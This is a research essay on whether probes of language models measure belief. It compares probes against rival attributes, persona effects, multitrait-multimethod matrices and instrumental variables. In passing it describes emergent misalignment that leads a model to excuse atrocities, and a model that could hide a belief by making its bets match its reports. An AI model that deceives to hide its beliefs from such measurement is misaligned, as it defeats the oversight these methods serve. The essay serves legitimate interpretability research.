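Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts in chat format, then added questions where the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers become training examples, with "Yes" labelled as true. The false answer follows the instruction and had more than 99% of the probability, so the true answer in these examples is neither compliant nor likely.

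The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on those two tests mostly confirm that the training worked as designed. The results with personas are more informative because the probe's training data contained none. In the same-prompt design, it scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The probe trained on paired replies did better on Gemma 3, scoring 0.934. The first probe also did worse with some fictional characters, falling to 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that there is so much text about these characters' worlds that models mix facts about them with facts about the real world.

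It is less clear that removing the rivals explains the improvement. Reading the plain-statement probe at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word, raised its same-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898 without the extra questions. Adding the extra questions raised the score less, from 0.885 to about 0.975, although only they repaired the compliance score. Of the older probes, the one trained on paired replies had the best same-prompt score, 0.901, and the worst compliance score, 0.032, so obeying a rule about brackets may have little to do with staying in character.

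The results for the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 show the risk of relying on a list of tests. The probe scored 1.000 on the original responses, likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 in the same-prompt design. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other rival explanations remain to be found.

The combined effect of the known rivals could also produce this pattern. Suppose a score gives truth a weight of 1 and each of three rivals a weight of 0.4, with random error of 0.15. When one rival favors the false answers, true answers score 0.6 higher on average, and the AUROC is 0.998. When all three do, true answers score 0.2 lower, and the AUROC is 0.17. Researchers could test this explanation on data where two rivals at a time favor the false answers.

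The follow-up question may also contribute to the problem. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might treat "Did you lie?" as a question to the character, who would consider the official account of the moon landing the lie. Nora's prompt may not have this effect because it only describes her private opinion.

### Sensitivity to context

Coherence with context is the hardest alternative to distinguish from belief, because beliefs should also respond to evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes respond to the right parts of the context. It used pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", where the first statement should make the second more probable. It then replaced the first statement with an unrelated one or with random characters, neither of which should affect the second statement's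 probability.

On science questions, one probe of Llama 2 7B gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after statements that supported them and 0.24 after statements that contradicted them. But on average, random characters moved its output 1.04 times as much as a relevant statement did, and unrelated statements moved it 0.90 times as much. Training a probe with the relevant statements present reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. The figures include random fluctuations because they measure the size of each change but not its direction. Unlike an AUROC near zero, they can't distinguish a rival attribute from noise.

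Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the first statement towards falsity along the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of conclusions that the statement supported by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions, even though irrelevant text also affects it. Instructions can also change which direction researchers find. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking the model to assess truth changed the learned probes and how well they transferred between tasks.

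Longer conversations can reverse a probe on particular topics. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) first told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. A direction that had separated true from false answers then ranked false answers above true ones. The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples added, much as von Klinski and colleagues later did with orders to answer wrongly.

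The retrained probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with a claim to be a god. The probe came to rank false answers about chakras above true ones, while its results for basic science stayed roughly the same. So training against disobedience does not guarantee that a probe will keep working during a long role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their new probe only on single questions.

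Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's results shifted back and forth as Gemma took each side. The changes were just as large when the researchers replayed a dialogue written by another model, but much smaller after a clearly fictional story.

### Whose belief a probe should follow

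Political personas produce a similar pattern. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied truth probes trained without a persona. On uncontroversial facts, accuracy stayed high in all but one case, where it fell from 97% to 88%. On disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona and below 50% with the conservative one. A researcher who checked the probe only on uncontroversial facts would have missed the change on disputed claims.

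If a researcher wants to measure the model's default belief, a probe that follows the persona is wrong by definition. But if belief is whatever representation guides the model's current behaviour, a probe that classifies "The Sun orbits the Earth" as true while the model plays Ptolemy could be right. This probe and one that tracks the default belief would then measure different things, and comparing their accuracy against one set of labels would be a mistake.

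Researchers can establish the default belief before the role-play begins, but it may not be a fixed standard. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the assistant persona to a direction in a model's activations and finds that some ordinary conversations can move the model away from that persona. Smith and colleagues say that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. If a prompt has really changed the belief, the earlier default is no longer a valid standard.

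Sturgeon and colleagues tested how deep such changes go. They gave models historical personas and compared two groups of claims that are false today: those that people of the period accepted and those they rejected. Because all the claims are false, a difference in how the two groups' scores change reflects the persona. They also told the model, after it had asserted a claim, that many experts disagreed, and they asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

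The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The first two rows cover claims that the persona would have accepted. The last row covers false claims by a model with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow material such as harmful medical advice. The rise in probe score in that row is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

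| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a more intensive method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting alone also changed the probe scores little. For these lighter forms of role-play, a probe whose scores followed the character would have poorly predicted what the model would stand by, though it would have done better after Open Character Training. Within the lightly trained personas, the model was somewhat more likely to stand by claims with higher probe scores when challenged, keeping about 27% of high-scoring claims and about 7% of low-scoring ones.

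A claim's plausibility makes its probe score harder to interpret. Claims that people once believed scored 0.43 after the lighter training, which had raised their scores by only 0.05. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 without any persona, well above the average false statement. The model may have been less sure that these claims were false, or the probe may have responded to how reasonable they sounded. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with facts that researchers had implanted by training. Probes designed to distinguish the implanted facts from true statements succeeded except with the most plausible ones.

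Acting could also explain the results of the behavioural tests, because a good actor would defend a character's views and reason from them. The models with historical personas still had instructions to play the character during these tests. A stronger test would remove the instructions and give the model a task where staying in character has no purpose, such as planning a spacecraft's route after it has played Ptolemy. If the model still put the Earth at the centre, acting would be a less likely explanation.

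## Multitrait-multimethod designs for belief

A probe can pass tests against every known rival and still agree poorly with the model's reports and choices. The three measures can also agree for reasons unrelated to belief. A multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) design checks for both problems by measuring several attributes with several methods and comparing the correlations among all the measurements.

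### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The design comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test score as depending on both an attribute and the method used to measure it. Scores on a courtesy questionnaire depend on how courteous people are and on how they tend to answer questionnaires. Differences in scores that come from the way of measuring are called method variance.

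A study with only one method cannot detect method variance. Campbell and Fiske describe interviews in which people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64. The same people also described their fathers and bosses on a checklist, and the interview and checklist measures of their attitude to their boss correlated at −0.10. Much of the 0.64 correlation therefore probably came from the interview method rather than from a general attitude to authority.

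The matrix contains the correlation between every pair of measures. Each entry is one of four kinds, depending on whether the two measures share an attribute, a method, both or neither. The examples below come from an invented matrix in the paper, and all involve the same measure.

| Attribute | Method | What the correlation indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability | 0.89 |
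| Same | Different | Convergent validity | 0.57 |
| Different | Same | Related attributes, method variance or both | 0.51 |
| Different | Different | Related attributes, related methods or both | 0.22 |

Campbell and Fiske propose four comparisons:

1. Measures of the same attribute by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more than measures that share neither attribute nor method.
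3. They should also correlate more than measures of different attributes by the same method.
4. The attributes should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the rest test discriminant validity. The measure in the table does well because 0.57 is higher than both 0.51 and 0.22. But the second method's measure of the same attribute correlates at 0.68 with its measure of another attribute. This exceeds 0.57, so the second method's measure fails the within-method comparison.

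Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of psychology. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the classmates' scores for courtesy on a word-association test.

The test is more demanding when the methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two probes trained on different samples of the same labels would be near the reliability end. Campbell and Fiske also warn that researchers can only show that a measure is distinct from the other attributes in the matrix, not from every possible attribute.

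### Meaning from a network of predictions

To use the matrix, researchers need to know which correlations to expect. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already considered attributes for which no observable standard is adequate. They proposed that such an attribute gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other attributes and to observable things. Researchers support a test by confirming the network's predictions, including predictions that the test will be unrelated to some things.

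One of their examples is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so it also matters that the scores are unrelated to students' vocational aims. For the belief that the Sun orbits the Earth, a network might predict that a model with a stronger belief will accept worse odds on it and give less credence to its negation, and that changing the format of the answer will make no difference.

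Cronbach and Meehl point out that if a network predicts that two measures of an attribute will correlate and they do not, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the attribute. People with different networks can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one researcher defines aggressiveness as open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test detects repressed hostility will count against the test for the first researcher and in its favour for the second.

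Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that research on language models should adopt the network view. The main alternative is a causal account, on which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning. On another account, researchers judge whether the evidence justifies each interpretation of a score, but this does little to help them work out what the attribute is. Networks are also easier to test in models than in people, since researchers can give one model many more tasks than they could give one person.

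The argument is about capabilities and applies less well to beliefs. Researchers can test part of the causal account by steering a model along a probe's direction. They also have reason to want causal evidence, because a probe for common opinion could satisfy many of the same predictions as a probe for belief.

### Splitting a score into attribute, method and error

Psychologists later turned the matrix into a factor model. For attribute *i* measured by method *j*, the score is

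*Xᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼTᵢ + mᵢⱼMⱼ + Eᵢⱼ*

*Tᵢ* is the attribute, *Mⱼ* is the effect of the method and *Eᵢⱼ* is random error. The loadings *tᵢⱼ* and *mᵢⱼ* measure how strongly the attribute and the method affect the score. The earlier equation *X* = *B* + *S* + *E* included the method's effect in the systematic error *S*.

The version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea lets the attributes correlate with each other and the method effects correlate with each other. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that estimating it often fails, even with data simulated to fit the model. The software may find no solution or may return a negative variance, which is impossible.

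A simple case shows one reason for the difficulty. Suppose every score has a variance of 1, all the attribute loadings equal *t* and all the method loadings equal *m*. Any two attributes correlate at *φ_T*, and any two method effects at *φ_M*. The model then predicts

*same attribute, different methods: t² + m²φ_M*

*different attributes, same method: t²φ_T + m²*

*different attributes, different methods: t²φ_T + m²φ_M*

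These are three equations with four unknowns. If the correlations are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20, at least two explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Variance from the attribute | Variance from the method | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method effects are unrelated, and the attributes correlate at 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The attributes are unrelated, and the method effects correlate at 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

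Unequal loadings provide more information, but estimates are likely to be unstable when the loadings are nearly equal.

Under both explanations, *t²*(1 − *φ_T*) equals 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. This is the variance specific to one attribute. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of evidence relative validity, and they suspected that it might be all researchers could hope for in practice.

Researchers often simplify the factor model, for example by assuming that the method effects are unrelated or by leaving one of them out. Marsh and colleagues say that these versions are more stable but represent method effects less fully, and that experts don't agree on which to use. They recommend taking several measurements for each combination of attribute and method, using them to correct the correlations for random error, and then making Campbell and Fiske's comparisons on the corrected correlations, using significance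 tests. For a belief probe, these measurements could come from paraphrases of each statement. Their approach avoids the unstable model, but it does not settle whether the attributes or the methods are related.

### An invented matrix for belief

Suppose a researcher shows a model 500 answers to questions that each came with an instruction. One answer is "The Sun orbits the Earth", and the instruction was to use exactly five words. The answer is false but obeys the instruction, and its wording is common in books. The researcher measures three attributes of each answer by three methods.

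| Attribute | Probe | Report | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (B) | Trained on true and false statements | The model's probability that the answer is true | The odds at which it will bet that the answer is true |
| Text likelihood (L) | Trained to predict how probable a sentence is as text | The model's probability that a book contains the sentence | The odds at which it will bet that a book contains the sentence |
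| Compliance (C) | Trained on answers that follow or break instructions | The model's probability that the answer follows the instruction | The odds at which it will bet that a strict checker accepts the answer |

The numbers in the next table are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different methods of measuring the same attribute are in bold.

| | Probe B | Probe L | Probe C | Report B | Report L | Report C | Bet B | Bet L | Bet C |
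|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe B | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| Probe L | 0.62 | (0.92) | | | | | | | |
| Probe C | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.88) | | | | | | |
| Report B | **0.48** | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Report L | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0.78) | | | | |
| Report C | 0.20 | 0.12 | **0.58** | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | |
| Bet B | **0.45** | 0.22 | 0.14 | **0.66** | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.75) | | |
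| Bet L | 0.36 | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.24 | **0.58** | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.70) | |
| Bet C | 0.18 | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.22 | 0.18 | (0.80) |

The belief reports and belief bets pass. They correlate with each other at 0.66. Belief reports correlate with bets on the other attributes at only 0.24 and 0.20, and belief bets correlate with reports of the other attributes at 0.25 and 0.20. Within each of these two methods, belief correlates with the other attributes at 0.30 at most. The belief reports and bets therefore share something specific to belief, or at least absent from the measures of likelihood and compliance.

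The belief probe fails because it correlates more strongly with the likelihood probe (0.62) than with belief reports (0.48) or belief bets (0.45), although the latter two correlations would look respectable on their own. Random error does not explain this, because after correcting for reliability the probe still correlates more strongly with the likelihood probe (0.68) than with belief reports (0.57).

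Other entries suggest two causes. Probing seems to add some method variance, because the likelihood and compliance probes correlate at 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the corresponding reports and 0.18 for the bets. The belief probe also seems to respond to likelihood itself. It correlates at 0.40 with reported likelihood, while the likelihood probe correlates at only 0.25 with reported belief. These two figures should be similar if belief and likelihood were only related attributes. The standard factor model would not detect this problem because it assumes that no attribute affects a measure of another. The researcher could retrain the belief probe on statements whose truth is unrelated to their likelihood and repeat the comparison.

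Researchers have some advantages over psychologists here. They can check whether an answer follows an instruction and calculate how probable it is as text, so they can test whether a model's bets track these attributes before using bets to measure belief. They can also select answers so that likelihood and compliance are unrelated. If reports of likelihood still correlated with bets on compliance, it would have to be because the methods are related or a measure responds to the wrong attribute. This would help decide between explanations like the two above that fitted equally well.

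The matrix correlates scores across answers within one model, so differences in model size cannot affect the correlations. They could if the scores were correlated across models, because *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that factors extracted from benchmark results often act as stand-ins for model size. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 benchmarks, has to work across models because it compares how benchmarks rank them, but a study of one model's beliefs does not.

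Studies of confidence have filled in parts of such a matrix. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three channels of confidence, and cites work by Mahaut and colleagues that compared stated confidence, output probability and probes on the same items. Yamin and colleagues compared stated probabilities with diagnoses. Comparing several measures of one attribute can reveal disagreement but cannot show how much of any agreement comes from the methods.

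### Probes and ratings of affective states

The closest completed study concerns affective states, not beliefs. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes with numeric ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then continued the original without the question. To train the probes, they had each model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad, and compared the activations.

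The probes did well on two checks that did not involve ratings. When the researchers steered the models along a probe's direction, a judge model correctly identified which of two responses expressed the state more strongly in 63% to 97% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Responses written under an instruction to express a state also got higher probe scores in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31.

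The table shows how much the rating changed, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the probe score. The ranges cover the averages for the four states.

| Where the researchers read the probe | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Across the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next response in the original conversation | −0.02 to 0.04 |

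Among the combinations with a significant positive relationship, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings when applied before the question and 13.6% when applied after it. The ratings therefore tracked the probe mainly after the model had read the question, but the researchers wanted to know about the model's state before it.

The rating question also shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of the next response in the original conversation, and it changed the order of the scores. Scores at the start of consecutive responses normally correlated at about 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when one of the two responses came after the rating question.

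A neutral question about the length of the model's previous response caused an equally large shift. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a question changes the probed state, but the question may also change the probe's error. They trained the probes on ordinary prose but read them when the model was about to answer with a single digit. Every question in the study asked for a single digit, so a question that asked for a prose answer would help to separate the two explanations. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that a probe read just before the answer may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

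The ratings had poor discriminant validity. The probe for the state being rated was the strongest correlate of the rating in only 9 of 32 cases, and choosing one of the four probes at random would be right in about 8. When the researchers took the size of the associations into account, ratings were associated with the matching probe slightly more strongly than chance would predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

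Correlations between ratings of different states averaged 0.23. Correlations between the probe scores for those states averaged −0.10 before the question and about zero after it, so the ratings probably contained method variance. A model's ratings of itself were also related to its ratings of the user almost as strongly as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state better or match the right probe more closely.

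Steering changed the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 cases, which suggests that the models used these directions when they produced ratings. A report can therefore be causally linked to an internal direction without being specific to one state.

The results complicate the earlier advice to take a probe reading and a report from the same response, because the probe may then detect the answer instead of the belief behind it. Researchers could also take a probe reading before the question and compare how much the reading changes after it with how much it changes after a neutral question in the same format. If the probe agrees with the report only after the question, that agreement is weak evidence about what the model believed before.

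This study does not show how much a question disturbs a belief. A model's belief about the Sun may be more stable than its happiness score, because facts about the Sun do not depend on how a conversation is going. Beliefs about the user or about the model itself may be easier to disturb. The study also used models that are small by current standards, had them answer without reasoning first, and tested only one wording of each rating question.

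### Method variance in what models say about themselves

Personality tests offer more evidence about self-reports. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five traits, one with 300 items and the other with 44. They used the same 1,250 prompt variations for both questionnaires, created partly by adding short biographies, so that they could correlate the scores. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions.

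This test of convergent and discriminant validity was not very demanding, because both questionnaires asked the model to rate descriptions of itself and the researchers scored both from the probabilities of the possible responses. A tendency to answer at one end of the scale could affect both scores. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, agreement between these questionnaires is closer to reliability than agreement between a questionnaire and observed behaviour would be.

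Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with ratings of their behaviour. The 25 models answered 300 items, 30 times each, about tendencies common in language models, such as adding disclaimers. Human raters and judge models then rated samples of the models' behaviour. The self-reports were highly consistent, and the human ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.51 on average, but the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

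Even two kinds of self-report, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Answers were stable within each format, so a researcher who used only one would not have seen the disagreement.

The results for responsiveness, meaning how far a model adapts to and engages with users, suggest that language models may also share errors with each other. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. With 25 models and no correction for multiple tests, this difference is suggestive at most. If it is real, a judge model's agreement with another model's account of its beliefs is weaker evidence than a person's agreement.

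Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, identified one likely source of method variance. Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. For example, a neurotic person should agree with "I worry about things" but disagree with "I keep my cool". If *θ* is the trait, *b* is a bias towards one end of the scale and *m* is the scale's midpoint, the expected average answers are

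*ordinary items: θ + b*

*reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b*

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Depending on the trait, the averages correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 across 20,993 people and at 0.61 to 0.81 across 56 language models. Under this statistical model, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between language models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

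Bias also explains much of the models' apparent consistency. Across 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk, internal consistency fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. Measures with few or no reverse-keyed items looked highly reliable, but those with an even mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items had almost no consistency.

This bias is often called agreement bias, but some of the models leaned towards disagreement. Behavioural tasks showed it too. A model that prefers whichever gamble is labelled B will seem to like risk if B is always the riskier option. Bets can therefore share a bias with reports, and researchers who use bets should vary which option expresses belief.

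Reports about a statement and its negation allow the same separation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to "The Sun orbits the Earth" and 0.90 to "The Sun does not orbit the Earth". With a midpoint of 0.5,

*belief = 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.90)/2 = 0.20*

*bias = (0.30 + 0.90)/2 − 0.5 = 0.10*

The calculation assumes that the bias is the same for both statements and that the model understands the negation.

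The 81% to 90% figure probably does not apply to beliefs. It describes differences between models, which may have similar personalities because developers train them all to be helpful assistants. If so, even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining variation. One model's beliefs about different statements can range from near-certain rejection to near-certain acceptance, so the same bias would account for a smaller share of the variance.

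### One model and one text channel

The main objection to an MTMM study of belief is that the methods are never fully distinct. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods that give researchers no prior reason to expect shared variance, but probes, reports and bets all depend on the same model, and reports and bets are both text that the model writes in response to a prompt.

All three measures come from the same model, which is not a defect in itself. If the model has a belief, that belief ought to affect all three. Psychologists likewise take several measures from one person, such as a questionnaire and a task. The shared text channel is more troubling because it can make the measures agree even when the model has no belief.

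How much this matters depends on which correlations the shared channel affects. Suppose it adds 0.15 to every correlation between reports and bets in the invented matrix. Without it, the correlation between belief reports and belief bets would fall from 0.66 to 0.51, and their correlations with the other attributes would fall from 0.20–0.25 to 0.05–0.10. The gap between the belief correlation and the others would stay the same, so the evidence for relative validity would remain.

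The comparisons cannot detect a shared error that affects only the measures of belief. If a statement's plausibility raised both belief reports and belief bets but had no effect on the measures of likelihood or compliance, the matrix would still look excellent. Researchers could add plausibility as a fourth attribute, but only if they thought of it. Deception is harder to handle, because a model that is hiding a belief has a reason to make its bets match its reports. If the probe were the only accurate measure, it might then fail the comparisons because it disagreed with both.

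Campbell and Fiske recommend varying the data source, the setting and the scoring as much as possible when methods can't be completely independent. For belief, researchers could read the probe before asking the model anything, ask for the report in a separate conversation and replace the bet with an action in a longer task. For example, they could have the model write code to plan a spacecraft's route and check whether the code puts the Sun or the Earth at the centre. People or a fixed rule could score the code, which would avoid errors that a judge model might share with the model under study.

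Methods this different may not agree, and Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for disagreement: neither method measures the attribute, only one does, or the attribute is not a single thing. The third is a real possibility for belief, because the representation that a probe detects and the disposition that guides a model's choices could be separate attributes. Each would then need its own name and validation.

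## Instrumental variables for an unobserved belief

An instrumental variable lets researchers correct a slope for random error in a proxy without knowing the proxy's reliability. The instrument is a third variable that is correlated with the belief but not with the proxy's error, such as a second proxy or evidence that researchers add to the prompt at random. It does not have to measure belief well, or even on the same scale as the first proxy. But researchers have to defend assumptions that they cannot confirm from their data.

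### Dividing one covariance by another

As before, let the proxy be *X* = *B* + *E* and the outcome *Y* = *a* + *βB* + *e*, where *e* stands for everything else that affects the outcome. For an instrument *Z*,

*Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, B) + Cov(Z, e)*

*Cov(Z, X) = Cov(Z, B) + Cov(Z, E)*

If the last term in each line is zero, dividing the first line by the second gives *β*. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) states the three conditions behind this result. Applied to belief, they are as follows.

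| Condition | In symbols | Can data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument moves with the belief (relevance) | *Cov(Z, B) ≠ 0* | Only indirectly, through the proxy |
| The instrument is unrelated to the proxy's error | *Cov(Z, E) = 0* | No |
| The instrument is related to the outcome only through the belief (exclusion) | *Cov(Z, e) = 0* | No |

*Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) explains that researchers can check relevance by measuring how strongly the instrument and the noisy variable are associated, but often have to argue for exclusion in words. With belief, the relevance check is weaker than it looks, because an instrument that followed only the proxy's error would also correlate with the proxy.

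An instrument is weak if it barely moves with the proxy. Weak instruments magnify other errors because the estimate is divided by *Cov(Z, X)*, which is then small. Suppose *Cov(Z, e)* is 0.02 instead of zero. If *Cov(Z, X)* is 1, the estimate is off by 0.02, but if *Cov(Z, X)* is 0.05, it is off by 0.4. Sampling error grows in the same way. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) finds little cause for concern when economists use a single instrument to correct measurement error, provided reliability is reasonably high. Two good proxies for a belief would correlate strongly, so a weak instrument is more likely when the instrument is a piece of evidence and the belief is firm.

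### A second proxy as the instrument

In a 1994 paper, the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Alan Krueger asked twins about their own and each other's schooling, and used each twin's schooling as reported by the sibling as an instrument for the twin's own report. Researchers could similarly use a model's stated probability as an instrument for a probe's score.

Suppose the belief has variance 1 and each proxy's error has variance 0.5. Ordinary regression on the first proxy then recovers 1/1.5, or 0.67, of the true slope *β*. Using the second proxy as an instrument recovers the whole slope, because its covariance is *β* with the outcome and 1 with the first proxy. If the two errors have covariance *c*, the instrumental variables estimate becomes *β*/(1 + *c*).

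| Covariance of the two errors | Correlation between the proxies | Share of the true slope recovered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the last row the errors are identical, and the instrument does no better than ordinary regression. The first row could arise if a researcher asked the model for the probability of a statement and used one minus the probability of its negation as the instrument. A tendency to agree would push the two readings in opposite directions, and if that tendency varied between statements, the correction would overshoot.

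When the two proxies have the same variance, the calculation amounts to dividing the ordinary slope by their correlation, the same correction for reliability used with repeated readings. Unlike a repeated reading, an instrument can be a different kind of measure from the first. If it equals *k* times the belief plus error, *k* appears in both covariances and cancels, so a raw probe score can serve as an instrument for a stated probability.

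In 2019, Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV), a method that uses each proxy as an instrument for the other and combines the two estimates. It uses the data more fully than the one-way version and avoids an arbitrary choice of which proxy to correct. Unlike the one-way version, it needs both proxies in the same units, because otherwise it would combine slopes measured in different units.

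Error shared with the outcome can make the estimate too large. Suppose the outcome is how readily a model repeats a sentence. Both proxies respond to the sentence's familiarity, which has a variance of 0.25 and accounts for the shared error in the third row above. Familiarity also raises the outcome by one unit for each unit of its own. The instrument then gives

*(β + 0.25) / 1.25*

If *β* is 0.5, the instrumental-variable estimate is 0.60, while ordinary regression gives exactly 0.50 because its two biases happen to cancel. If belief has no effect, ordinary regression gives 0.17 and the instrumental-variable estimate is 0.20, so the correction makes the error larger.

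### Whether two readings have independent errors

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second proxy. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error repeated answers share. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and expressed each error in powers of ten.

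When a model answered the same question twice, the random parts of its two answers were unrelated. But across questions, the errors of the two answers correlated at 0.906, because a model that overestimated a quantity once usually overestimated it again. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.591.

If belief proxies shared error to this extent, the instrumental variables estimate in the worked example would be 0.69 of the true slope with a second answer from the same model as the instrument, and 0.77 with an answer from another model. But Fortuna and Bertalanič measured error against the true quantity, so their correlations may overstate the shared error in belief proxies. If a model sincerely believed a wrong number and repeated it, they would count that as shared error, even though the answers reported the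 belief accurately. Repeated answers can't be used to measure the overstatement, because a model could repeat the same wrong number either because it believed it or because it consistently misreported its belief.

Using another model does not guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

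Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same architecture on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not detect a difference between same-family pairs and other pairs, but they compared far fewer models. Given both studies, it is unsafe to assume by default that models' errors are independent.

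### One Claude model as an instrument for another

A labour-economics study, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026), has already used one Claude model's scores as an instrument for another's. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 descriptions of work tasks for how much generative AI could help with them, and the study averaged these scores for each occupation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored a fifth of the same tasks. In a wage regression with 53,837 observations, the coefficient on Haiku's score was 0.080. It rose to 0.100 with Sonnet's score as the instrument.

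The first stage, which regresses Haiku's score on Sonnet's, had an F statistic of 111,917. F compares the variation an instrument explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. Economists traditionally worry about values below about 10, so this instrument is clearly not weak. But both shared signal and shared error raise F, and in the worked example the correlation between the proxies rises from 0.67 to 1 as the correction stops working. The number of observations also inflates F here, because everyone in an occupation has the same score.

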